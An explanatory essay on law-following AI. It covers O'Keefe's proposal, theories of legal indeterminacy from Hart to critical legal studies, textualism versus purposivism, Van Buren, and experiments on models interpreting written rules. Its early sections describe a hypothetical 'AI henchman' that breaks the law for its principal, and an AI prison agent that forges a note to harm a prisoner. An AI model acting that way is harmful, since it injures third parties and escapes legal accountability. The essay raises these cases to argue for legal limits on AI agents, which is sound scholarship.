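# Legal interpretation and legal indeterminacy as problems for law-following AI

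## Law-following AI and its need to interpret the law

Law-following AI (LFAI) is the proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The term also refers to an agent built this way. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, with little supervision. Its principal is the person or body it acts for. An LFAI has to decide what the law requires before it can obey, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to read legal texts and whether the law always has an answer. Most of the examples come from American law because the main proposal is American; other legal systems have their own sources of law and ways of reading them.

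### The proposal

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then at OpenAI, sketched the idea of law-following AI in an April 2022 blog post, *Law-Following AI 1*. He noted that a mover told to move a box efficiently still may not destroy other people's property on the way, and that an AI agent given the same task should steer around a vase in its path. Three years later, *Law-Following AI*, a *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argued in full that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law.

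O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the LFAI with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. A henchman still obeys many laws because the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain from breaking them, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Most alignment research aims at intent-alignment, or getting an agent to do what its principal intends. That alone does not rule out henchmen, because an intent-aligned agent commits fraud if its principal intends fraud. An LFAI is also intent-aligned, but within legal limits that its principal cannot lift. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), it is an open question whether developers can make an agent treat law as binding and not merely as a set of sanctions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for somewhat less. They want an agent to behave as a person who accepts legal duties would, whatever its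 mental states.

They give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and do not ask for obedience to every law. For example, the law against murder matters more than the law against jaywalking. They would also let an LFAI take some actions that it thinks may be illegal, since an agent that avoided all legal risk would be of little use.

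The case for law-following AI is strongest for agents that work for governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff acted on a forged note. An AI agent also does not fear prison or disgrace, so the threat of punishment deters it much less. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore insist on law-following AI for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and incarceration, but take no firm position on private users.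 They suggest that Congress could refuse to fund government agents that have not passed a test of law-following.

In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge, England, for the first workshop on law-following AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) published its record the following May in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, and much of it concerns the proposal's weak points. Some participants doubted, for example, that the law could fairly impose duties on AI agents without granting them some rights, such as a right of appeal.

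### Why law and not moral values

Developers could give agents moral limits instead of legal ones. Researchers call this value-alignment, and the problem is that somebody has to choose the values. Google ran into this problem in 2024, when its Gemini image generator, which it had tuned to show a range of people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

The workshop proceedings list four advantages of law as a constraint. Democratic enactment gives it legitimacy. Law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, such as constitutions, statutes and decided cases. Its prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones. And unlike morality, it has procedures for settling disputes about what it means.

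The last three of these depend on interpretation. If the sources are agreed, an agent knows which texts to read but not what they mean. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in the proceedings whether an LFAI should be a textualist, who goes by a statute's words, or a purposivist, who goes by its aim, but they don't answer. Precision varies greatly between rules. The law of war forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is out of proportion to the "military advantage", which nobody knows how to calculate. As for procedures, a court normally rules after the event, but an agent has to choose beforehand, so it can benefit from the court's authority only by working out what the court would say or by reading the law as well as the court would.

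The legitimacy of law may also depend partly on who interprets it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in a footnote to the article, holds that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism, but an AI agent is neither by default.

These points weaken the four advantages, but law still compares favourably with ethics, which has no agreed texts and no court of appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that legal arguments are easier to assess than moral ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of the broader field, still lists law's ambiguity, inconsistency and contested nature among its open questions.

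### From hard-coded rules to language models

Earlier scholars mostly expected programmers to pick a few legal rules, translate each into a formal test, and install the tests before release. This method works for a speed limit, which only requires a car to compare two numbers, but not for a duty to drive with reasonable care, because nobody can list in advance everything that care might require. Mark Chinen, whom the Fordham article cites, warned in 2016 that "law cannot always be reduced to a set of rules of decision". Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey pointed out that if a court ordered a robot to ignore race, someone would have to turn the order into code. Ashley Deeks saw the same problem in autonomous weapons, whose programmers would need to encode every applicable rule of armed conflict because no human would intervene between the system's decision and the shot.

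O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say these worries made sense when AI systems ran on rules written by hand. Language models instead learn how words are used, including legal terms, by training on enormous amounts of text. They can work directly from the text of a statute, and with a search tool they can find last month's amendment, which a hard-coded rule would miss. Law firms are now a market for these models. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model with settings and tools for professional legal work.

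Language models removed the need to translate law into code. But Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero had also stressed that law is open to interpretation and often calls for creative reasoning, which is as true for a model reading English as it was for a programmer.

### How well models handle legal questions

The article's evidence is dated. It cites GPT-4, which applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. By 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, 88.56%. The next two models scored within 0.3 points of it, so the test now barely distinguishes the leading models.

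Law professors preferred an AI model's answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Toohey (2026), *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. The sixteen professors first answered 40 contract law questions themselves, then graded answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from the model. They also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

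Research from scratch is harder. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 413 questions written by practising American attorneys and tools for searching the web and case law. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages about nine items, and its citations are sound. The best of thirteen models passed 42.9% of the time. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 55.77%, on Vals AI's running leaderboard, also called *Legal Research Bench*.

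An answer can fail under this rule merely because it omits a required statute, even if it reaches the right verdict about legality, which is what an LFAI most needs to get right. Drozdov and colleagues report that models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted items, which include the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. This figure is a fairer guide to an LFAI's prospects than the pass rate. It is still a high error rate for an agent with power over people, though the newest models presumably do better.

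Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, so it relied far more on finding and reading law than on remembering it. Every model also did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict. The pass rate on these questions was 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest.

The benchmark excludes hard cases, in which competent lawyers still disagree after studying the legal materials. It includes a question only if the answer is objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Even so, attorneys who graded the same answers against the same checklists agreed on only about 83% of the items.

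An AI that can answer a legal question may still fail to notice that one exists. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks supply questions on which a lawyer has already done the preparatory work. Consistent with this, most strong models in *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended tasks in Chinese law, scored higher on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation. An AI agent receives an order, and no lawyer or examiner has first identified the legal questions it raises.

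### From an order to a decision

One of Vals AI's published sample questions can be turned into such an order. A Virginia haulage company picks out two refrigerated trailers, which a finance company buys and leases to it for 60 months. After four months the compressors fail. The manufacturer goes bankrupt, leaving its warranty worthless, and the haulage company tells its AI agent to stop paying the finance company.

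The agent must first find the applicable law, here the rules for "finance leases" in Virginia's statute on leases. Then it must read those rules, which make a business customer's promise to pay irrevocable once the customer accepts the goods. Next it must apply them to the facts. The haulier chose the trailers, the finance company bought them only to lease them, and the haulier saw the purchase contract before signing and later accepted delivery. So the haulier must keep paying for trailers that do not work, as the AI-written answer on the site correctly concludes.

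Finally, the agent acts, asks or refuses. Breach of contract lies outside the core of criminal and constitutional law, so an LFAI bound only to that core might warn its principal and then comply. If the principal instead told it to forge a payment record, it should refuse.

O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* reduced this last step to a few lines of pseudocode with three branches. If an action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another AI system, and weighs the likely legal consequences against the benefit to the principal. Otherwise, it takes the action. Most of the difficulty is in the second branch, because there are at least five reasons an agent can be unsure whether an action is illegal.

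One is doubt about the facts. The agent may know the rule on finance leases but not whether the haulier saw the purchase contract before signing, which an email may settle.

Ambiguity arises when words have two meanings. Suppose a rule requires a licence to export "software and cameras designed for surveillance", and an agent's principal wants to send accounting software abroad. If "designed for surveillance" describes only the cameras, all software needs a licence, but if it describes both items, accounting software doesn't need one. Both readings are clear, and the agent has to choose between them.

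A vague term has a single meaning whose boundary is unclear. A ban on sending someone "an excessive number of messages" covers five hundred in a night but not one. For some numbers in between, a dictionary definition of "excessive" cannot settle whether the ban applies.

The trailer lease shows that a reader can be unsure about a legal question that has an answer. Someone who has never heard of finance leases may not know whether the haulier has to pay, but the statute settles the question, and they can find the answer by looking it up.

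Research does not help with indeterminacy, where the legal materials do not fix one answer. For example, two statutes could take effect on the same day, one ordering clinics to erase a patient's file on request and the other ordering them to keep every file for ten years. If nothing in the statutes, the cases or the accepted rules of interpretation ranked either duty above the other, an agent would have no answer to find, however much it read. Theorists have long disputed how often this happens. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart expected it at the edges of rules, while the critical legal studies movement found it almost everywhere.

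Legal uncertainty, in the sense of not knowing what the law requires, covers both the lease and the clinic, and an agent may find them hard to tell apart, since in each it sees arguments on both sides. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to measure part of the problem. It imagines a set of reasonable interpreters, each of whom relies on the text, has legal or practical support for the method used, and reasons consistently. Each decides whether an agent's actions comply with the rules, and the entropy of their verdicts, a standard measure of spread, approximates how ambiguous the rules are in that situation. For a yes-or-no verdict in which a share *p* of the interpreters find a violation, the entropy is

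$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This measure is 0 when all the readers agree, about 0.47 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. A high value gives an agent reason to slow down, but it does not identify the kind of doubt. An even split among ten readers could mean that the law has no answer, or that five of them overlooked the controlling case.

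## Open texture and the claim that law is indeterminate

How serious a problem legal indeterminacy is for law-following AI depends partly on how common it is. Much of the debate over how common it is has focused on a hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park.

### The rule against vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is much less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones around it. The core has to exist, because people could not communicate using the word "vehicle" unless they agreed on some standard examples. In the penumbra, the wording does not settle the case, so a judge has to decide what the rule should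 cover.

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", borrowing the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A rule with open texture has clear cases and unforeseen cases that its words do not settle. Hart traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet is probably thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. When a child turns up in a toy car with an electric motor, someone has to weigh the quiet of the park against the child's fun, which the council never did. Hart said that judges have discretion to make this choice, and compared their power to the rule-making that legislatures delegate to government agencies.

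Courts reduce the penumbra as they decide cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) describes how each decision on a disputed phrase becomes a precedent with which later readers can compare new cases. If courts have banned electric scooters from the park and allowed pushchairs, a lawyer advising a client about a powered wheelchair can compare it with both.

Hart also rejected the idea that the law is simply whatever judges decide. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's ruling is final even when it is wrong, but the players can apply the same scoring rule themselves. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". An AI agent choosing an action is in the position of a player, and in a core case it can apply the rule itself before any court has ruled.

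Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked the idea of the core. Suppose some local patriots want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men: a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was sleeping, but the rule seems meant for the other man. Fuller concluded that readers understand even easy cases by asking what a rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as holding that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

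Fuller's examples support a weaker claim, that ordinary meaning can give the wrong result. A commuter who drives across the grass to save time still breaks the rule on any plausible account of its purpose. In the introduction to a 1983 collection of essays, Hart conceded that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that its words leave open. Purpose can therefore resolve doubt about a case as well as create it. An AI agent that only matched words to dictionary entries would prohibit the memorial and find no violation by the man with the pillow.

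### Whether hard cases have right answers

Hart thought that some hard cases had no answer until a judge supplied one. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community and the legislators are deeply divided over whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious. Dworkin thinks the question may still have a right answer. Nobody knows for certain whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether he did.

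A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty to refuse to enforce one that is not valid. Lawyers assume that one of these duties always applies. Dworkin considers two ways they might be wrong. First, there might be a third category between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. He replies that a legislature could create one, such as an "inchoate" contract that judges may enforce or not as they think right, but that lawyers treat "invalid" as the negation of "valid". Second, there might be no third category and still no answer, as when someone's age lies on the border of middle age.

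Dworkin answers this second possibility with his broader theory. He argues that the law includes the moral principles that best fit and justify its settled parts, so a judge has more to go on than one vague word. In a mature legal system with many statutes and decisions, he expects a perfect tie between two answers to be extremely rare.

This argument depends on the claim that moral principles are part of the law. Hart's followers would say that Dworkin's judge makes a moral choice and then calls it law. Dworkin also offers no procedure for proving which answer is right, so two able judges can follow his theory and still disagree. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests that an AI system could aspire to be something like Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman skill and patience, but adds that not everyone accepts Dworkin's view of law.

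### The indeterminacy thesis

Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement in American law schools that peaked in the 1980s, went much further than Hart. The indeterminacy thesis associated with it holds that legal materials determine the answer in few cases or none. In *The Player and the Cards* (1984), Joseph Singer set a demanding standard for determinacy, under which a body of doctrine must cover every case, avoid contradiction, direct the judge to a result and contain the means of its own revision. Singer argued that American law has never come close to meeting it.

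One argument that law is indeterminate is that it rests on contradictory principles. Contract law, for example, lets people look after their own interests but also requires them to consider each other's. If a seller knows that a cellar floods and doesn't tell the buyer, self-reliance favours the seller and regard for others favours the buyer. The critics argue that a judge can find respectable authority for either principle and that nothing in the law ranks them.

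Critics also argue from precedent. Suppose a court has fined someone for riding an electric scooter through Hart's park. The decision could be read broadly, as banning anything on wheels that carries a person, including a bicycle, or narrowly, as banning only motors. The judgment can't determine how broadly it should be read, so a judge who later hears a case about a bicycle has to choose. If judges make such choices all the time, the critics say, their politics must explain much of what they attribute to the law.

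Duncan Kennedy's *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986) examines legal indeterminacy from the judge's point of view. Kennedy imagines being a judge who sympathises with striking bus drivers. The company has hired replacements, the strikers lie down in the road to stop the buses, and the company asks for a court order against them. At first the law seems to favour the company. The judge then searches the cases for a good argument for the strikers and finds that legal materials, like a builder's, can be reshaped in some places but resist in others. The judge can find out how far they can be reshaped only by trying.

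Singer's and Kennedy's essays support different versions of the thesis. The strong version is that the law fixes the answer in no case, and the moderate version is that it leaves many important cases open. Singer's essay supports the strong version. In a passage quoted in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* (Capps, 2025), he boasted that critical scholars had shown legal reasoning to be "indeterminate and contradictory", and he mentioned no exceptions. Kennedy's essay supports at most the moderate version, because a judge who might fail to find an argument is under some constraint.

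### Easy cases

Lawrence Solum's 1987 article *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* distinguishes indeterminacy from underdeterminacy, which weakens the strong version of the indeterminacy claim. The law is indeterminate about a case if every imaginable result is compatible with the legal materials. It is underdeterminate if the materials rule out some results but leave more than one. Dworkin mentions a statute that sets a prison sentence of three to five years. The statute doesn't settle whether the judge should impose three years or four, but it rules out ten. Much of the critics' evidence shows only that judges have some choice, which is underdeterminacy.

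The principles behind contract law are also a poor guide to how often its rules conflict. Ken Kress objected in 1989 that Singer's kind of argument "assumes that the forces and motivations which produce law become law". Legislators may compromise between self-reliance and regard for others by requiring sellers to disclose flooding and nothing else, and that rule can be clear. Similarly, Boeglin argues in discussing AI that inconsistency in the law obscures its high-level purposes more than it obscures how the law applies to particular circumstances.

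Kress and Frederick Schauer both replied to the strong version by pointing to easy cases. Schauer's 1985 article "Easy Cases" drew on the United States Constitution, which gives each state two senators and requires a president to be at least thirty-five. Nobody sues to seat a third senator, and such cases are easy to overlook because law students and professors mostly read appeal court decisions, which seldom involve easy cases.

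Capps cites an economic model, published by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, that explains why. In a simple version, a plaintiff claims a sum *J* and puts the chance of winning at *P*, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at *D*. A trial would cost them *c* and *k* respectively. The plaintiff will settle for anything above *PJ* − *c*, and the defendant will pay anything up to *DJ* + *k*. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, which means that

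$$P - D > \frac{c + k}{J}$$

If a claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000, the two sides have reason to go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than thirty percentage points. Two competent lawyers will seldom disagree that much about an easy case, so it settles or never becomes a dispute. Doubtful cases are therefore heavily overrepresented in court, compared with all the situations to which the law applies.

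Even in that sample there is a good deal of agreement. Boeglin cites figures showing that federal appeal courts upheld more than 90% of trial courts' decisions. This somewhat overstates the consensus, since appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points, but such a high rate would be strange if the law settled nothing.

The critics replied that some outcomes are predictable, but that the legal materials do not make them so. Gary Peller argued in 1985 that the age rule for presidents could be read as a requirement of maturity, which some younger people would meet. In his view, lawyers dismiss this reading because they share habits about which questions to take seriously. Singer also thought that convention and the culture of legal institutions make many decisions predictable even though doctrine does not.

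The rejoinder is partly right, since every text needs interpretation and a community with different habits might read the Constitution differently. But the meaning of "thirty-five" also depends on shared convention. If relying on convention made a rule indeterminate, recipes and bus timetables would be indeterminate too, and calling law "indeterminate" would no longer identify a defect in it. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that conventions can change and that lawyers may mistake their own politics for common sense.

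### Capps's defence of the view that law never runs out

Most legal scholars now hold that the law sometimes gives no answer. Capps argues, tentatively, that American law may always give one. He offers two pieces of evidence. First, disciplinary bodies have punished judges who decided close questions by tossing a coin, which is hard to explain if those questions had no legal answer. Second, judges almost always write as though the law required their decision, so anyone who thinks it often doesn't must call them insincere or confused. The second point is weak, since judges have good reason to present a close decision as a compelled one. The punishments are harder to explain away. A legal duty to deliberate seriously might account for them, but Capps replies that if the considerations were truly balanced, any choice would be as arbitrary as a coin toss.

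Capps also tries to show that the law has ways of filling its gaps. The rule of lenity resolves doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In any lawsuit, one side has the burden of persuasion and loses if it fails to make its case. Suppose a town bans yellow houses and sues the owner of a house on the border between yellow and orange. If it is neither true nor false that the house is yellow, the town cannot show that it is, and the owner wins. Other rules rank conflicting laws. For example, the Constitution overrides a statute, and a later federal statute overrides an earlier one. If a contradiction survived all these rules, as with the clinic ordered both to erase and to keep a file, judges would still have a legal duty to decide for the common good.

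A sceptic can ask about a house on the border between "yellow" and "borderline yellow", where it is unclear whether the tie-breaker applies at all. Capps replies, as a last resort, that the judge can always make an educated guess. A cook who cuts two tablespoons from a stick of butter cannot find the exact spot, but is still following the recipe. Capps thinks even the hardest legal question is more like cutting the butter than guessing a randomly generated number, where there is nothing to follow.

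These devices suit a judge better than an AI agent. Burdens of persuasion decide who wins a lawsuit, and an agent choosing a paint colour is not a party to one. If the town sues the owner, the borderline house may stay as it is, but if the owner has to prove to a licensing board that the colour is allowed, the board may reject it. The duty to serve the common good binds public officials, so it does not directly guide an agent that works for a paint shop. The agent can still use Capps's method indirectly, by estimating what a court following these rules would decide.

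### The argument against law-following AI

The indeterminacy thesis suggests an argument against law-following AI. An agent can follow the law only where the law has an answer, and often it has none. In those cases the agent makes policy, although nobody elected it to do so.

The opening premise is too strong. A judge who imposes four years under a statute that allows three to five is following the law, even though the law does not require exactly four. An agent can likewise follow the law by staying within the range it allows. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a cargo bike is a vehicle, has no such range. A judge who faces that question must rule for one side, but an agent with a parcel to deliver can usually avoid it by sending the parcel around the park. The premise is strongest when every option may be illegal, as in the clinic's case.

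Whether the law "often" has no answer depends on whose theory is right. If Hart, Kress and Schauer are right, most of an agent's work, such as ordering stock and paying invoices, falls within the core. Most of it is also easy on Fuller's account, provided that the agent understands what rules are for. If Dworkin or Capps is right, the law almost always has an answer but the agent may get it wrong, which is a less serious objection than that the agent makes policy. The moderate indeterminacy thesis does support the premise for many important cases. The strong version supports it in every case, but it also implies that no person or company has ever followed the law, so it gives no special reason to doubt AI agents.

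Easy cases may nonetheless be less common for AI agents than for people. Principals who want something of borderline legality done will have their agents do it, and agents will also do things that no legislature foresaw, where Hart expected rules to be indeterminate. The frequency of easy cases in daily life is therefore a fair guide to an agent's routine tasks, but not to its most dangerous ones.

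The critics' point about convention does little to help the argument. If shared habits make easy cases easy, a language model trained on a vast body of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn them, and an agent built on it can reach the expected answer whatever its source. The point instead weakens law's claim to democratic legitimacy, because voters do not choose the legal profession's habits as they choose legislators.

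*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* replies that all rules in natural language share this problem, including the principles that AI companies write for their own models. For an agent identifying the owners of anonymous accounts, an instruction to "respect privacy" is no clearer than a statute. Law at least has partial remedies: rules about how to make and change rules, precedent, and accepted methods of interpretation. This is a good reply to anyone who would replace law with a company's list of principles. But the remedies work less well for an agent acting alone, because courts set precedents only after somebody brings them a dispute.

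The conclusion that the agent "makes policy" has some judicial support. Showalter's *The Supreme Court Versus the Construction Zone* cites a 2019 opinion in which Justice Elena Kagan wrote that once the law has run out, only "policy-laden choice" remains. In *Loper Bright* (2024), however, a majority of the Supreme Court held that every statute has a single best meaning, however obscure. American judges must therefore keep looking for an answer, but the ruling cannot show that there always is one.

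Boeglin discusses a related objection, that law is an incomplete guide because it forbids some actions without choosing among the rest. He replies that AI systems will mostly act on somebody's behalf, so that person can choose among the lawful options. If two hotels are both legal to book, the traveller picks the one they prefer. This works where the law has no rule, but not where it is unclear whether the law forbids something, because a principal who wanted that thing would always resolve the doubt in favour of having it.

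Boeglin answers that, on unsettled questions, the law guides the AI system's own conduct, and the system does not resolve disputes in a way that binds others. A cyclist who decides that a bicycle is not a vehicle makes no law by riding into the park, and a court can still impose a fine. The same is true of an AI agent that runs errands for one person, but much less true of one that works for a benefits office and reads a doubtful rule against every applicant, most of whom will never appeal. A private agent can also come close to this if millions of people use copies of the same model, because the model's reading of an unsettled rule then operates almost as a rule itself.

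## Textualism and purposivism as methods for an AI agent

How a model reads an unsettled rule may depend on its method of interpretation. American judges mostly use one of two theories. Textualists hold that a statute means what its words conveyed to a reasonable reader when the legislature enacted it. Purposivists hold that judges should read a statute to serve the legislature's purpose in enacting it.

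### The case for each theory

Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner defended textualism in their 2012 book *Reading Law*. They wrote that a statute's words come first and that "what they convey, in context, is what the text means". Legislators vote on the words, and citizens can read them before they act, but nobody can look up what several hundred legislators intended.

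Much of the book catalogues canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, readers interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the items before it. If a park bans "cars, lorries, motorcycles and other vehicles", the other vehicles are probably motor vehicles and not pushchairs. Under the negative-implication canon, readers treat a list as complete, so a rule that admits "guide dogs and police dogs" to a park excludes pets. But canons can conflict. In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn matched 28 canons with 28 counter-canons. For example, under the surplusage canon courts give every word some effect, but under its counter-canon they may ignore a word included by mistake.

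Critics say that textualism leaves judges as free as they were before. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, give the example of a Florida judge who struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport in 2022. The case depended on the meaning of "sanitation". The judge found two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and chose the first, which excludes masks. Two later textualist analyses reached the opposite conclusion. Textualists reply that every method needs judgement, and that outsiders can check an argument about words more easily than one about aims. Scalia wrote that a good textualist is "not a literalist", because context rules out many dictionary senses.

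The classic statement of purposivism comes from *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that the Harvard professors Henry Hart (no relation to H.L.A. Hart) and Albert Sacks completed in 1958. They told judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes, to decide on that basis what purpose to attribute to the statute, and to choose the reading that best carries out that purpose. But they did not allow judges to give a statute a meaning that its words cannot have.

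The main objection to purposivism is that many statutes are bargains. Suppose a law bans lorry deliveries at night but exempts dairies, because members from farming districts would not have voted for it otherwise. A judge who narrows the exemption to keep nights quiet undoes the deal that got the law passed. Purposivists can answer that legislators make no deal about cases they never imagined, so there is no deal to undo in those cases.

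In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006), John Manning, then a Harvard law professor, argued that the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Both read words in context, and textualists consult a statute's purpose when its words are unclear. They disagree when the words are fairly clear but fit the purpose badly. Textualists then give priority to evidence about how people use the words, and purposivists to evidence about the problem the legislature faced. If Manning is right, the choice between the two methods will make no difference to most of an AI agent's decisions.

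### Van Buren and the computer-intrusion statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a good test of both methods because AI agents often log in to other people's computers. The Act criminalises accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

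Textualism and purposivism can each lead to a question that the method itself does not answer. For example, a charity might have a password for a donor database whose terms allow searches only for fundraising, and the director might tell the charity's AI agent to look up an old school friend's address. A textualist would note that the password is valid, so the access is not "without authorization", and would then ask whether the charity is "entitled so to obtain" the address. A purposivist would ask what problem Congress was trying to solve. The search is lawful if that problem was hackers breaking in, but it may be a crime if the problem was the misuse of stored information.

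The Supreme Court faced nearly the same facts in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not broken the statute.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "so". She read it as referring to the method of obtaining information just mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer one is authorised to access. On that reading, a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed to open the database, so his reasons did not matter. Barrett added that Congress had removed wording from the 1984 version of the law that expressly covered people who used their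 access for unauthorised purposes.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, also argued from the text, but he focused on the word "entitled". He reasoned that people are entitled to things only in certain circumstances. A valet may drive a customer's car to a parking space but not take it for a joyride, and Van Buren was likewise entitled to obtain licence-plate records only for police work.

So in 2020 an AI agent instructed to read the statute as a textualist could not have determined whether the donor search was a crime. The ruling now makes that search fairly safe under this statute, though it may still breach the charity's contract. But the Court declined to decide whether written terms, as well as technical barriers, can put part of a computer off limits. If the contract barred the agent from a folder that its password still opened, the agent would again be unsure whether opening the folder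 was a crime.

### What happens when models are told how to read

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested whether naming an interpretive method makes models agree. The researchers took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models and rewrote them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five freely downloadable models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

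The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. Five judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can split in only three ways. A 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0 and a 4–1 vote has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. For a 3–2 vote,

$$H = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that replies must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. They failed to agree on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which together imply a 3–2 split about half the time. They disagreed because the rule does not make clear whether every reply must recognise this right, even one that only gives a recipe for soup.

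The researchers then gave the models twelve methods of interpretation, one at a time. The "narrow" method imitates textualism and the "broad" method imitates purposivism. The other ten come from Scalia and Garner's canons, including the harmonious-reading canon, which favors readings that make the parts of a text compatible. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

| What the reply must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
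|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad; harmonious reading) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonious reading) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplusage) |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |

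Naming a method lowered average disagreement in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and method, though often only slightly. No method worked best for every rule, and the broad method slightly increased disagreement about human control. Some methods also created disagreement in conversations where there had been none.

A model given no interpretive method still tends to favour one reading. When the narrow and broad methods led a model to opposite verdicts, its verdict without instructions showed which way it leaned. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, although most leaned towards the narrow one on a rule against offending non-Western cultures.

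The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. They had one model interpret each rule using all twelve methods, then trained or prompted a smaller model to revise the five rules on which the interpretations differed most. One revision changed an instruction to "discourage and oppose" torture into an instruction not to "promote or condone" it, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet the soup recipe plainly obeys the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Another revision replaced a duty to minimise long-term risks to humanity with a duty to include an original song or rhyme that promotes good behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the new rule has little to do with the risks the original addressed.

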